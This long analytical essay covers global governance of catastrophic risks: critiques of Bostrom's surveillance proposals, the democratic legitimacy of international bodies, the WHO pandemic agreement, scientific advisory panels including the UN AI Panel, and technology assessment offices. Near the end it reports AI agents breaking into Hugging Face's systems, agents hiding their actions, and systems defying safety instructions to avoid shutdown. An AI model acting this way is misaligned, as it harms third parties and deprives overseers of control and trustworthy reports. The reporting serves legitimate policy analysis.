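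The argument does not support mass surveillance for every global problem. If the danger came from slowly accumulating pollution, authorities could penalise polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escaped, though they would still need a way to make reluctant states do their share. Bostrom also lists serious dangers of his remedies. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government controlled by a harmful ideology might never allow an alternative. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers, and he suggests starting with narrower measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines.

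### Replies to Bostrom

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. States caused the disasters that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 percent of Cambodia's. A global state would have better tools for mass killing, and it would want the most destructive weapons to stay in power.

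Tabarrok also doubts that a global authority would use its power well. Governments can already tax carbon emissions within their borders, but few have a national carbon tax and most subsidise fossil fuels. This is probably his best point, because Bostrom explains what powers such an authority would need but says much less about why its leaders would use them as he intends.

Tabarrok instead favours faster research, which he expects to produce defences as well as dangers. Cheap and effective vaccines, for instance, could protect people from a biological attack. This works only if a defence exists and arrives in time, which does not happen in Bostrom's worst cases. A commenter on the essay says Tabarrok overstates Bostrom's position, because the demand that every state monitor its citizens applies only to the extreme biological case.

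Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, are more concerned with what frightened governments do. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to reassert their authority and conceal how they exercise it. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which underpins much of its surveillance, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. In response to nuclear weapons, it extended military secrecy and gave the president sole authority to order a nuclear attack. One study that Cremer and Kemp cite found that more people died in natural disasters when governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. People who fear extinction may accept almost any measure, so an expert body could endanger freedom by exaggerating a threat, even if it had no powers of its own.

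Cremer and Kemp think researchers give too little attention to banning or pausing dangerous technologies. They cite a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification, which the United States had used in Vietnam to try to lengthen the monsoon. Research on weather modification seems to have declined after the treaty. But governments may have been willing to give up this weapon because its value was doubtful, so the case is weak evidence that they would give up one they badly wanted.

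Cremer and Kemp are not quite fair to call surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", because he offers no overall judgement. But they have reason to worry about how officials will read him. In his summary for policymakers, he writes that a general defence against easy mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and a busy minister might not read the qualifications.

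They would put such proposals to democratic debate, believing that citizens would reject the most extreme ones. Citizens may be less cautious just after an attack. The US Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1 weeks after the September 11 attacks.

### Whether an international body can be democratic

Other critics worry less about tyranny than about losing self-government. The political scientist Robert Dahl concluded in *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) that they cannot. Citizens elect a parliament, which supports a government, which appoints diplomats, who bargain with other diplomats. Voters can hardly tell who made the final decision, let alone remove that person. Dahl had earlier described the underlying dilemma, in which a larger political unit can deal with more of the problems that affect its citizens but gives each citizen less influence over what it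 does.

Giving the organisation a vote of its own does not solve this. *A comment on Dahl's skepticism* points out that member states differ greatly in population and that many are not democracies. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu has the same vote as India, which has more than 100,000 times as many people. If votes were weighted by population, governments that were not freely elected would cast a large share of them.

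Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2009), in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, accept that international bodies can reduce popular participation but deny that this makes them bad for democracy overall. They think critics compare these bodies with an idealised version of national politics. A state that refuses all outside obligations gives up a way to influence foreign policies that affect its citizens. Every modern democracy keeps some decisions away from direct majority control, for example by giving them to courts or central banks. In their view, democracy also requires limits on special interests, protection for minorities, and informed debate, and an international body can help with all of these.

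Suppose a tariff on sugar costs each of 50 million households $10 a year, or $500 million altogether, and earns 100 producers $4 million each, or $400 million. The country loses $100 million, but no household will campaign over $10, while every producer will fight to keep the tariff. A trade agreement that makes lower tariffs at home a condition of access to foreign markets can give exporters a reason to lobby against the sugar producers, which benefits households.

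Minorities can gain from an outside court. In 1981 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Northern Ireland's criminal ban on sex between men, and Britain repealed the ban the next year. International rules can also improve debate if they require a government to publish its evidence and answer questions from experts it did not choose.

These aims can conflict with what voters want. In 2005 the same court ruled that Britain could not bar all convicted prisoners from voting, but in 2011 the House of Commons voted 234 to 22 to keep the ban. Keohane and colleagues could point out that the court was defending the right to vote, and Dahl could answer that elected legislators had clearly made their choice. The court could not force Parliament to comply, and the dispute ended years later when Britain confirmed that a small number of prisoners on temporary release could vote.

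Gartzke and Naoi (2011), in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, object that international organisations are as political as national governments, and that an interest group that has captured politicians at home will try to do the same abroad. They cite research which found that campaign contributions from private financial institutions heavily influenced American legislators' votes on funding the International Monetary Fund. Other studies suggest that countries have used foreign aid to buy votes at the UN and the International Whaling Commission. Most international organisations hold no competitive elections, so voters cannot punish corruption there as they can at home.

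They also dispute Keohane and colleagues' trade example, a 1934 American law that led to lower tariffs. It was a domestic law that let presidents make deals with one country at a time, and it was meant to help exporters. Consumers gained only as a by-product. In the sugar example, too, one organised group defeats another, and households benefit because their interests happen to match the exporters'.

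Gartzke and Naoi's most basic objection is that good results do not make a process democratic. A wise foreign governor might improve public health without giving anyone more say. In *Constitutional Democracy and World Politics* (2011), Keohane and colleagues reply that Gartzke and Naoi confuse participation with representation and misquote them on this point. A rule that limits a majority's power may make government represent more of the people by protecting those who would otherwise always lose.

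The misquotation is real, but pointing it out does not rebut the evidence on capture. Keohane and colleagues are more convincing when they say that the effect depends on the particular body, the issue and the country's own institutions. Lobbyists have less reason to capture a weak body that controls little money and cannot impose rules, but such a body also has less power to restrain lobbyists at home. Gartzke and Naoi make a similar point about limiting organisations to tasks that create few winners and losers.

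### Safeguards and how they fail

Governments use several safeguards to keep international bodies from overriding citizens. The most basic is consent, which means that a state normally has to follow only the treaties it has accepted. This protects countries from rules imposed by outsiders, but it gives less protection to a country that cannot realistically refuse, and little to citizens who did not choose their government.

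In many countries, a treaty changes domestic law only after the legislature passes a statute. This requirement stops diplomats from making law by themselves and lets legislators word the new rule narrowly. But legislators may have to either accept a finished text or face serious consequences for rejecting it. A government that dominates its legislature can also add powers that the treaty never required and blame them on its international obligations.

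A reservation lets a state join a treaty without accepting every part of it. When the United States joined the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1992, it refused a duty to ban war propaganda and incitement to hatred, because this could conflict with its constitutional protection of speech. It also weakened one of the treaty's protections by reserving the right to execute people for crimes they had committed as children.

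The right to leave protects a country if the body changes after the country joins, but it also makes penalties easy to escape, as Kyoto showed. The government decides whether to leave, rather than the people the treaty protects. Venezuela left the American Convention on Human Rights in 2013, so Venezuelans could not take later abuses to the convention's court.

Published reasons make arbitrary decisions harder to defend. The Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism* discusses Kant's test, under which an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. A body that had listed a country because a powerful member disliked it could hardly say so. But it could publish a respectable reason and keep the real one private, particularly if the evidence was secret.

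Parliamentary scrutiny gives legislators a chance to object before their government commits itself. In Britain, ministers must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can delay ratification by voting against it. But Parliament cannot amend the treaty, the government need not arrange a debate, and the rule does not apply to non-binding agreements. The United States has gone further on these since 2023 by requiring officials to report significant ones to Congress, though usually after making them.

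Courts can protect individuals whom the other safeguards miss. After the September 2001 attacks, a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because he had been given no chance to see or answer the evidence. The Security Council then created an ombudsperson to review requests to be removed from the list. Kadi could win because the EU had turned the listing into binding law. If a government merely follows informal advice, there may be no legal measure for a court to annul.

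Governments can also limit a body's mandate by writing down what it may not do, as they did in the WHO's pandemic agreement.

### The pandemic agreement

Governments began work on the agreement in December 2021, when many poorer countries were still short of COVID-19 vaccines. Opponents in several countries soon claimed that it would let the WHO order lockdowns or compulsory vaccination. WHO officials denied this. The fear had some basis, because in parallel talks on the International Health Regulations, some governments had proposed that countries commit to following the WHO's emergency recommendations. Negotiators later dropped the idea.

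To answer the critics, negotiators added a clause to the pandemic agreement. It denies the WHO's secretariat, including the director-general, any authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies. It also bars the secretariat from requiring countries to ban travellers, mandate vaccines or impose lockdowns.

The clause did not satisfy everyone. In the committee vote in May 2025, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. Slovakia, which had demanded the vote, and Italy both abstained and raised concerns about sovereignty. The United States had already left the talks after announcing in January that it would withdraw from the WHO. The clause may have helped keep hesitant governments from voting no, but it was unlikely to persuade people who distrusted the organisation that wrote it.

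The clause also guards against only one possible threat to freedom. National governments ordered the 2020 lockdowns under their own laws, and it leaves them free to do so again. A government can still cite the WHO's advice as its reason.

The WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it does not bind any country yet. Countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The annex is meant to get samples and genetic data to researchers quickly and give countries fair access to the resulting vaccines and treatments. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that talks in September ended without consensus on what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, or on which laboratories and databases should take part. In November, governments repeated their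 aim of finishing in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The remaining obstacle is mostly a dispute over who must share what with whom, although the public argument was largely about sovereignty.

### Why a weak body is not always safe

An international body that cannot coerce anyone is unlikely to become a world tyranny, but it can still help national governments, which have police and prisons, restrict people's freedom. For example, governments have used the Financial Action Task Force's anti-money-laundering standards to pressure charities and critics.

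A more recent example is the UN convention against cybercrime, which Russia initiated and the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Members must give their authorities powers to collect electronic evidence, including by intercepting messages in serious cases. They also agree to help one another gather such evidence of serious crimes, which the treaty defines as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that this definition could cover acts that should not be crimes. If a country punishes insults to its ruler with five years in prison, it could ask another member for data about the person who posted them.

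The treaty's supporters reply that police need foreign help to investigate online fraud and the sexual abuse of children, and that the text contains safeguards. The treaty says that none of its provisions permit the suppression of human rights. A country can refuse a request if it has good grounds to believe the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, and can usually refuse if the act is not a crime under its own law. Democracies with independent courts may well use these provisions. But two repressive governments can grant each other's requests, and the treaty has no court that the person under surveillance could turn to.

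When a treaty contains both surveillance powers and safeguards, weak enforcement undermines the safeguards more. Many governments want surveillance powers anyway, so they will adopt them even without a penalty for refusing. The safeguards limit what those same governments can do, so they depend more on enforcement.

Informal agreements can also help a government avoid review by its own parliament and courts. In March 2016 EU leaders and Türkiye announced that Greece would send back migrants who crossed to its islands from Türkiye without permission, and the EU promised billions of euros to help refugees in Türkiye. They published the deal as a press statement rather than a treaty, so the European Parliament had no vote on it as an international agreement. When three asylum seekers challenged it, the EU's General Court ruled that it had no jurisdiction, because the national leaders had acted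 for their own countries and not as an EU institution. The leaders had an urgent reason to move quickly, but the deal seriously affected people's lives, and governments can claim urgency for many other decisions too.

Weak international bodies also leave people without help when their own government abuses them. The 2022 review of treaties found no significant benefit from human rights treaties, none of which had formal enforcement. Public criticism is a poor substitute for enforcement because it mainly affects democracies.

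The European Court of Human Rights offers more protection because individuals can take their own governments to it and its judgments are binding. But it depends on governments to carry out those judgments, and the strongest penalty its parent organisation, the Council of Europe, can impose is expulsion, which can hurt the people the court is supposed to protect. After the Council expelled Russia in 2022, Russians lost the right to bring cases to the court over anything their government did after 16 September of that year.

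## How international scientific panels turn evidence into advice

Scientific panels have even less power than the courts and committees described so far, because they neither make rules nor penalise anyone. A panel can affect policy only if governments believe its findings and are willing to use them. Oweke argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these conditions are hard to meet together. Heavy government involvement damages the scientists' credibility, but governments may ignore a report they had no part in.

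Five bodies handle this conflict in different ways. Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Governments founded IPBES, a similar body for biodiversity, in 2012. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) advises members of the Montreal Protocol on replacing ozone-destroying chemicals. The International AI Safety Report began at a 2023 summit in Britain, and the UN AI Panel is the newest of the five.

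| Body | Who sets the question | Who picks the experts | Who approves the text | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments, after experts propose an outline | Elected scientists, from nominations | Governments approve the summary line by line | Six to seven years |
| IPBES | Governments, from requests | An expert committee, mostly from government nominations | Governments approve the summary line by line | About three years |
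| TEAP | Governments, in their yearly decisions | Governments appoint the main panel | The panel | Yearly, with a full assessment every four years |
| International AI Safety Report | The summit set the subject; the chair and writers decide the contents | The chair and organisers; governments nominate advisers | The chair and writers | Roughly yearly, with short updates |
| UN AI Panel | A UN resolution sets the subject; the Panel decides the contents | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints | The Panel | Yearly, with briefs in between |

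### Choosing the question and the experts

An IPCC assessment starts with experts meeting to propose an outline, which governments then approve or change. This makes the report more likely to cover what ministers want to know, but it lets governments exclude awkward subjects. IPBES works in much the same way.

Members of the Montreal Protocol ask TEAP narrower questions. They might ask whether asthma inhalers can work without a restricted propellant, or how much money poorer countries will need over the next three years. Governments can easily use the answers because each one informs a decision they already have to make. But a panel that answers only such questions could miss a problem that nobody has asked about.

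Governments and research organisations nominate the IPCC's authors, and governments nominate at least four fifths of IPBES's authors. A ministry is more likely to trust a report if it knows some of the people who wrote it, but the ministry can also decline to nominate its critics.

Many members of TEAP and its committees work for companies that make or use the chemicals. They often know better than academics whether a substitute works in a real factory, though they may favour their employers' products. Competition limits this bias, since a company that sells a substitute has good reason to contradict one that says no substitute exists.

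### Drafting and review

The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors and cited more than 14,000 studies. Outside experts commented on the first draft, and experts and governments commented on the second. The authors had to answer all of the comments, about 78,000 in total.

Even this much checking can miss a serious mistake. In a 2007 report, the IPCC said without a sound scientific basis that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and it did not retract the claim until 2010. An outside review that year led it to tighten its procedures and adopt a policy on conflicts of interest.

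The International AI Safety Report has about 100 contributors, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Around 30 governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the chair and writers have the final say. This lets them work much faster than the IPCC, but it also makes it easier for a government to say later that it never agreed with the findings.

### Line-by-line approval

At the end of an IPCC assessment, delegates from member governments go through the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence until nobody objects. The authors attend and can reject wording that the evidence does not support. Governments accept the much longer underlying report without negotiating its text.

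In the 2023 session on the IPCC's synthesis report, Saudi Arabia resisted a Finnish proposal to call fossil fuels the root cause of climate change. Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting* also says Norway weakened language on cutting emissions. China tried to remove a sentence saying that carbon pollution must fall by two thirds in 12 years to hold warming to 1.5°C, but was willing to keep the same figures in a chart.

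Governments sometimes cut large parts of a summary. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, one of the authors, complained that delegates had removed almost three quarters of the IPCC summary's section on international cooperation. The full chapter survived, but few ministers read full chapters. His experience may not be typical. In 2016 Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts and final versions of IPCC summaries and found that government review generally made them longer. The extra text can add useful detail, but it can also make the main point harder to find.

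In return, governments are supposed to find it harder to disown a summary they approved. This does not always work. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

### The dispute over the next IPCC reports

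Governments can also hold up an assessment without disputing any of its findings. The three main reports in the IPCC's next assessment will cover physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. Governments have failed at six in-person meetings in a row to agree on when to publish them. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* cites an observer's account of "once-routine" issues becoming deeply controversial.

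Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, reports that many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028, in time for the Paris Agreement's second stocktake. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those resisting this timeline. They say a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of reviews and let more countries take part.

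These are reasonable concerns, since the IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025. But the least developed countries, which would presumably gain most from wider participation, want the faster schedule. Some of the countries opposing it sell a lot of oil and gas, and may not mind if the stocktake goes ahead without the reports.

The positions on the IPCC's schedule are closer than the deadlock suggests. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four schedules left after the October meeting in Addis Ababa. All four put the physical science report in April or May 2028. Two would finish the other reports by October 2028, and two in 2029. The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even the fastest schedule would deliver only one of the three reports before then. Under the two faster schedules, the other reports could still inform the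 political talks at the end of the year.

The same disagreement delayed the IPCC's budget. Governments agreed on a 2027 budget on 4 December 2026, less than a month before the existing one ran out, and postponed talks on the schedule until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC officially described the discussions as constructive. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on physical science, called that description "optimistic" and even "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). He said the work could continue, but under very difficult conditions.

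Long meetings also affect who gets to decide. A 2025 session in Hangzhou overran by more than 30 hours, and Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* reports that many small delegations had to leave before the final decisions. The rule that everyone must agree does not protect delegations that cannot stay until the end.

### Advice that feeds binding decisions

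TEAP's reports have more direct consequences. Under the Montreal Protocol, members must review their limits on chemicals at least every four years, using expert assessments. They can tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers, if necessary by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratification. Governments decide whether to change the limits, but they do not negotiate the wording of TEAP's reports.

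Each year, TEAP usually reports in spring, governments question it at a summer meeting, and it answers before they decide in autumn. For example, rich countries had to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages ozone, by 2005, except where farmers had no workable alternative. A specialist committee examined each request for an exception and recommended an amount. In 2003 the experts could narrow the argument over the large American requests, but they could not settle how much hardship American farmers should bear. Governments failed to agree and had to hold an extra meeting the next year.

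A panel can therefore connect science with policy without having governments approve its reports. TEAP has done so partly because its questions are technical and its readers have already agreed on a goal. A panel on AI has neither advantage, since governments disagree about which risks matter and whether they want common rules.

### How governments designed the UN AI Panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) provides for a panel of 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible. The panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, excluding military uses. It must publish one report a year that is relevant to policy but does not tell governments what to do, and can add shorter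 briefs when it thinks they are needed.

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but the choice of experts was more contentious. Inquirer reports that the Secretary-General picked them from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies reviewed the applications. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the American representative called the Panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The United States also complained that the selection had not been transparent. The list includes two American and two Chinese experts.

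Governments had already disagreed about how much control to keep. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, says the bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and have a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The final text gives governments no right to review or approve a report, and it contains no rules of procedure for the Panel because governments could not agree on any. At the IPCC and IPBES, an assembly of all member governments decides such rules. The Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work them out while producing the reports. Britain urged the members to agree on how they would weigh evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided.

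No government can edit the Panel's findings, but governments kept some influence over its funding and its future. The Panel relies on existing UN resources and voluntary donations, so enough governments acting together could leave it short of money. In September 2027, the General Assembly can also decide whether the Panel should continue, as part of a wider review of UN digital policy.

There was more agreement about keeping the Panel independent of technology companies. Yet four of its members work mainly for large American ones. *Panel Members*, published by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, lists a laboratory head at Microsoft, research leaders at Google DeepMind and Meta, and the chief scientist of Salesforce. Ukraine raised a different conflict of interest when it abstained from the vote: the Russian member is a manager at a state-owned bank.

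Four in 40 is a small share, and a panel with no one from industry might misunderstand how companies build their systems. TEAP has relied on industry experts for decades, but in its field some companies gain from stricter rules while others lose. The largest AI developers may share an interest in avoiding strict rules, which would make their employees less likely to correct one another.

The resolution requires members to disclose their conflicts of interest, but it does not require the disclosures to be public. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties would not prove that anyone changed a finding, but published declarations would let readers judge for themselves.

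### What the preliminary report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) held its first meeting in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's central warning is that AI is improving faster than people can measure or govern it. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the best models' scores rose from 36 percent in 2023 to about 95 percent. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the top score rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026.

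Scores like these are becoming harder to interpret. A model may have seen the answers in training, or may recognise a test and behave differently. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that the companies choose to share. The report calls the outcome an "evidence dilemma", because clear evidence of a danger may arrive too late to prevent it.

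A second group of findings is about who controls the technology. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 percent. Private companies produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025. Most countries cannot inspect or test the most advanced systems they use, so buying access gives them little say over how those systems work.

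The benefits of AI also depend on the services available around it. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved many patients' sight because a network of clinics already existed to treat them. The effects on jobs vary too. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 percent relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect.

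The Panel openly states in its report what it does not know. It found more than 40 types of tools for governing AI, from laws to company codes, but little evidence about which work. It also could not determine whether gains on individual tasks will add up to faster economic growth, or how much AI increases the risk that someone will deliberately start a pandemic.

The Panel reviews other people's research and did not test any models itself. Amandeep Gill, the UN envoy whose office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, therefore went too far when he described the realities in its report as "independently verified", according to the UN (2026). For its account of how companies control safety testing, the Panel cites the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads, so the two reports are not separate pieces of evidence on this point.

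*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism. In its report, the panel warns against letting developers assess themselves, yet it relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The report lists its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel presents a "smoothed broad consensus" when its task was to record disagreements, and does not explain why it gives so much space to catastrophic risks. They say none of this is evidence of capture.

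The complaint about funding is hard to rebut, though the problem would be easy to fix. The complaint about consensus is only partly fair, because the report sets out conflicting evidence on jobs and growth. But it does not show how many members doubted a particular claim, or how confident the others were. The IPCC uses standard terms such as "high confidence" to show how certain its main findings are.

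Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI describes machines that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who build them. The wording matters because other bodies may copy it. But elsewhere the panel's report says plainly that private firms decide what data to use, which safeguards to apply and when to release a model.

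The Panel plans to publish its first full report in 2027, in time for the second Dialogue in May. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the co-chairs of that meeting must also hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These understandings will inform the September review that may decide the Panel's future. By then, the Panel will have published only one full report.

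### Whether panels change policy

Major assessments often come shortly before major agreements. The IPCC's first report appeared in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992. IPBES warned in 2019 that about a million species faced extinction. In 2022, governments agreed to protect 30 percent of the world's land and sea by 2030, and the text of their agreement cites the IPBES report.

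This sequence is weak evidence that the reports caused the agreements. Governments commission assessments when they are already worried about a problem and may be preparing to negotiate, so rising concern could explain both the reports and the agreements. Campaigners were calling for the 30 percent target before the IPBES report came out.

Tracing a single decision gives somewhat better evidence. In October 2018, days after the IPCC published its report on 1.5°C, British ministers asked their official climate advisers whether the country needed a tougher emissions target. The advisers drew on the report and recommended cutting net emissions to zero by 2050, and Parliament put that target into law in June 2019. The report clearly prompted the request, but other factors may also have contributed to the law. There were school strikes and large street protests that spring, the cost of wind power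 had fallen sharply, and the outgoing prime minister wanted a legacy.

The ozone case is more persuasive because the experts changed what governments thought was possible. In 1987 governments agreed only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Two years later, a technology panel that preceded TEAP concluded that governments could cut their use by at least 95 percent by 2000. In 1990 governments agreed to end it by that date. Other things had changed too. For example, the evidence that the chemicals caused the ozone hole had grown stronger, and DuPont, the largest producer, had promised to stop making them. Still, governments could hardly have set that deadline with confidence if their experts had said it was impossible.

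In the polluted-air example, a cut costs a country 3 and brings it 2. If a panel discovers a method that costs 1.5, every country gains by cutting, whatever the others do. If it instead finds that pollution is more harmful than people thought, and the benefit rises from 2 to 2.5, cutting still costs a country more than it brings. Each country still prefers to leave the work to others, even though the report is correct and alarming. A panel is therefore more likely to change policy by showing that a solution is cheap, or that a country faces a serious danger it can reduce by itself, than by showing that a shared problem is worse than expected.

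Research on environmental assessments suggests that their influence depends on more than scientific quality. In a 2006 book, the political scientist Ronald Mitchell and colleagues concluded that an assessment has influence when its audience finds it credible, relevant to a decision and fair to different views. Each audience judges this for itself, so an American regulator and a minister in a small island state may read the same report and disagree about all three.

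### Whether a panel on AI can be both current and careful

Critics could object that a panel on AI would have to either publish quickly, without checking its work properly, or review it as thoroughly as the IPCC does and publish after the technology has moved on.

The preliminary report cites a study that found the length of software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. If that continued, a report's figure for this length would be half the current value four to seven months after it was measured.

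| Age of the evidence | Growth in task length if it doubles every seven months | Growth if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 15 months | 4.4 times | 13 times |
| 3 years | 35 times | 512 times |

If an annual report takes three months to write, its evidence will be about 15 months old by the time the next one replaces it. On IPBES's three-year schedule, the figures would be useless. Even a short delay can matter. The first full International AI Safety Report was finished in early December 2024 and published in late January 2025. In between, OpenAI announced much better test results for a new model, and Bengio had to add a note about them at the front.

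The first half of the objection is right about measures of what AI can do, but much less so about the Panel's other findings. The concentration of computing power, the shortage of independent testing and the neglect of most of the world's languages will not change much in a year, so the Panel has time to review what it writes about them properly.

The second half is harder to dismiss, because the Panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months. It held one in-person meeting and more than 60 online ones, and left wider consultation with outside experts for later. The report shows signs of haste. Its list of 386 references includes several works twice, and its disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning unanimous. These errors are harmless, but they suggest that nobody had time to check the report thoroughly, and a misread study would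 be harder to spot than a repeated reference.

The Panel's first brief, published on 21 September 2026 as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, is a more demanding test. It assessed an incident from that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the Panel's conclusions, including that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked and, more seriously, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. The July report had described AI systems that, in laboratory tests, broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The brief added an important case from outside the laboratory within months, which a panel on the IPCC's timetable could not have done.

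But the two conclusions need different amounts of checking. Investigators can establish fairly quickly which precautions were missing. To explain why the agents acted as they did, researchers need to compare many cases and rule out other explanations, ideally with access to the company's records. The brief draws on wider research and does not predict a severe loss of control. Still, Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and this one dealt with one of the most disputed questions in the field.

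A panel can reduce the problem by publishing twice. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that working groups release preliminary drafts as soon as they approved them, and final versions after consulting a wider committee of experts. TEAP's spring and autumn reports already work roughly like this. But journalists and ministers may remember the first version and miss the correction. The UN AI Panel labelled its September brief an "advance unedited version", which will help readers only if a reviewed version follows and shows what changed.

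## What a global technology assessment body could do without power to compel

The UN AI Panel reviews evidence about one technology and is not allowed to tell governments what to do. A global technology assessment body would cover many technologies and also compare policies governments could adopt. Nobody has created one, but national parliaments have run assessment offices since the 1970s. These offices cannot give orders to companies or ministries, so their record is a fair guide to what a global body could achieve through advice alone.

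### What national offices have done

The US Congress set up the first technology assessment body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), by a 1972 law, and it began work in 1974. Legislators wanted technical advice that did not come from the president's officials or from industry. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the office. Its reports usually described several policy options and their likely effects without recommending one. Plekhanov and Lim (2025), in *Technology Foresight and Technology Assessment for Sustainable Development*, a report for the UN trade and development agency UNCTAD, count more than 750 OTA publications, from full assessments to workshop proceedings.

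In 1983, for example, the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reviewed the research on lie detectors and found very little evidence that they worked for screening employees. Five years later, Congress banned most private employers from using them. Nobody can say how much the review contributed, because unions and civil liberties groups had campaigned for the ban, but it gave legislators a source that neither side had funded.

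Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995. Republicans had just won both houses after promising to shrink the government, and they wanted to start with Congress's own budget, which included about $22 million a year for OTA. Critics complained that its reports often came too late for the votes they were meant to inform. Some Republicans had also distrusted the office since the 1980s, when it cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for missile defence. A few of their colleagues tried to save it but failed. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen OTA by funding it again. A team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, now does similar work.

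European parliaments began to set up their own technology assessment offices in the 1980s. In Germany, parliamentary committees and party groups suggest subjects, the office checks whether a study is feasible, and a committee decides whether to go ahead. Recent subjects include deepfakes, working from home and offshore wind farms. Studies used to take about two years, so the office has added shorter formats. Its findings often come up in debates. Ministries have adopted some of its recommendations, though Plekhanov and Lim say the effect of any one study is hard to trace.

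Denmark went further in involving the public. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology asked a panel of ordinary citizens to question experts on gene technology and write its own conclusions. The panel objected to genetic engineering of animals, and parliament then left such work out of the first national biotechnology programme. Despite the board's reputation, Danish politicians withdrew its public funding from 2012, and it now works as a private foundation.

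More than 20 parliamentary offices belong to EPTA, a network that began in Europe and now has members as far away as Chile, Japan and South Korea. Members share their reports and meet every year, but EPTA has no research money of its own and has produced few joint studies (Hennen, Hahn and colleagues, *Technology Assessment in a Globalized World*, 2023).

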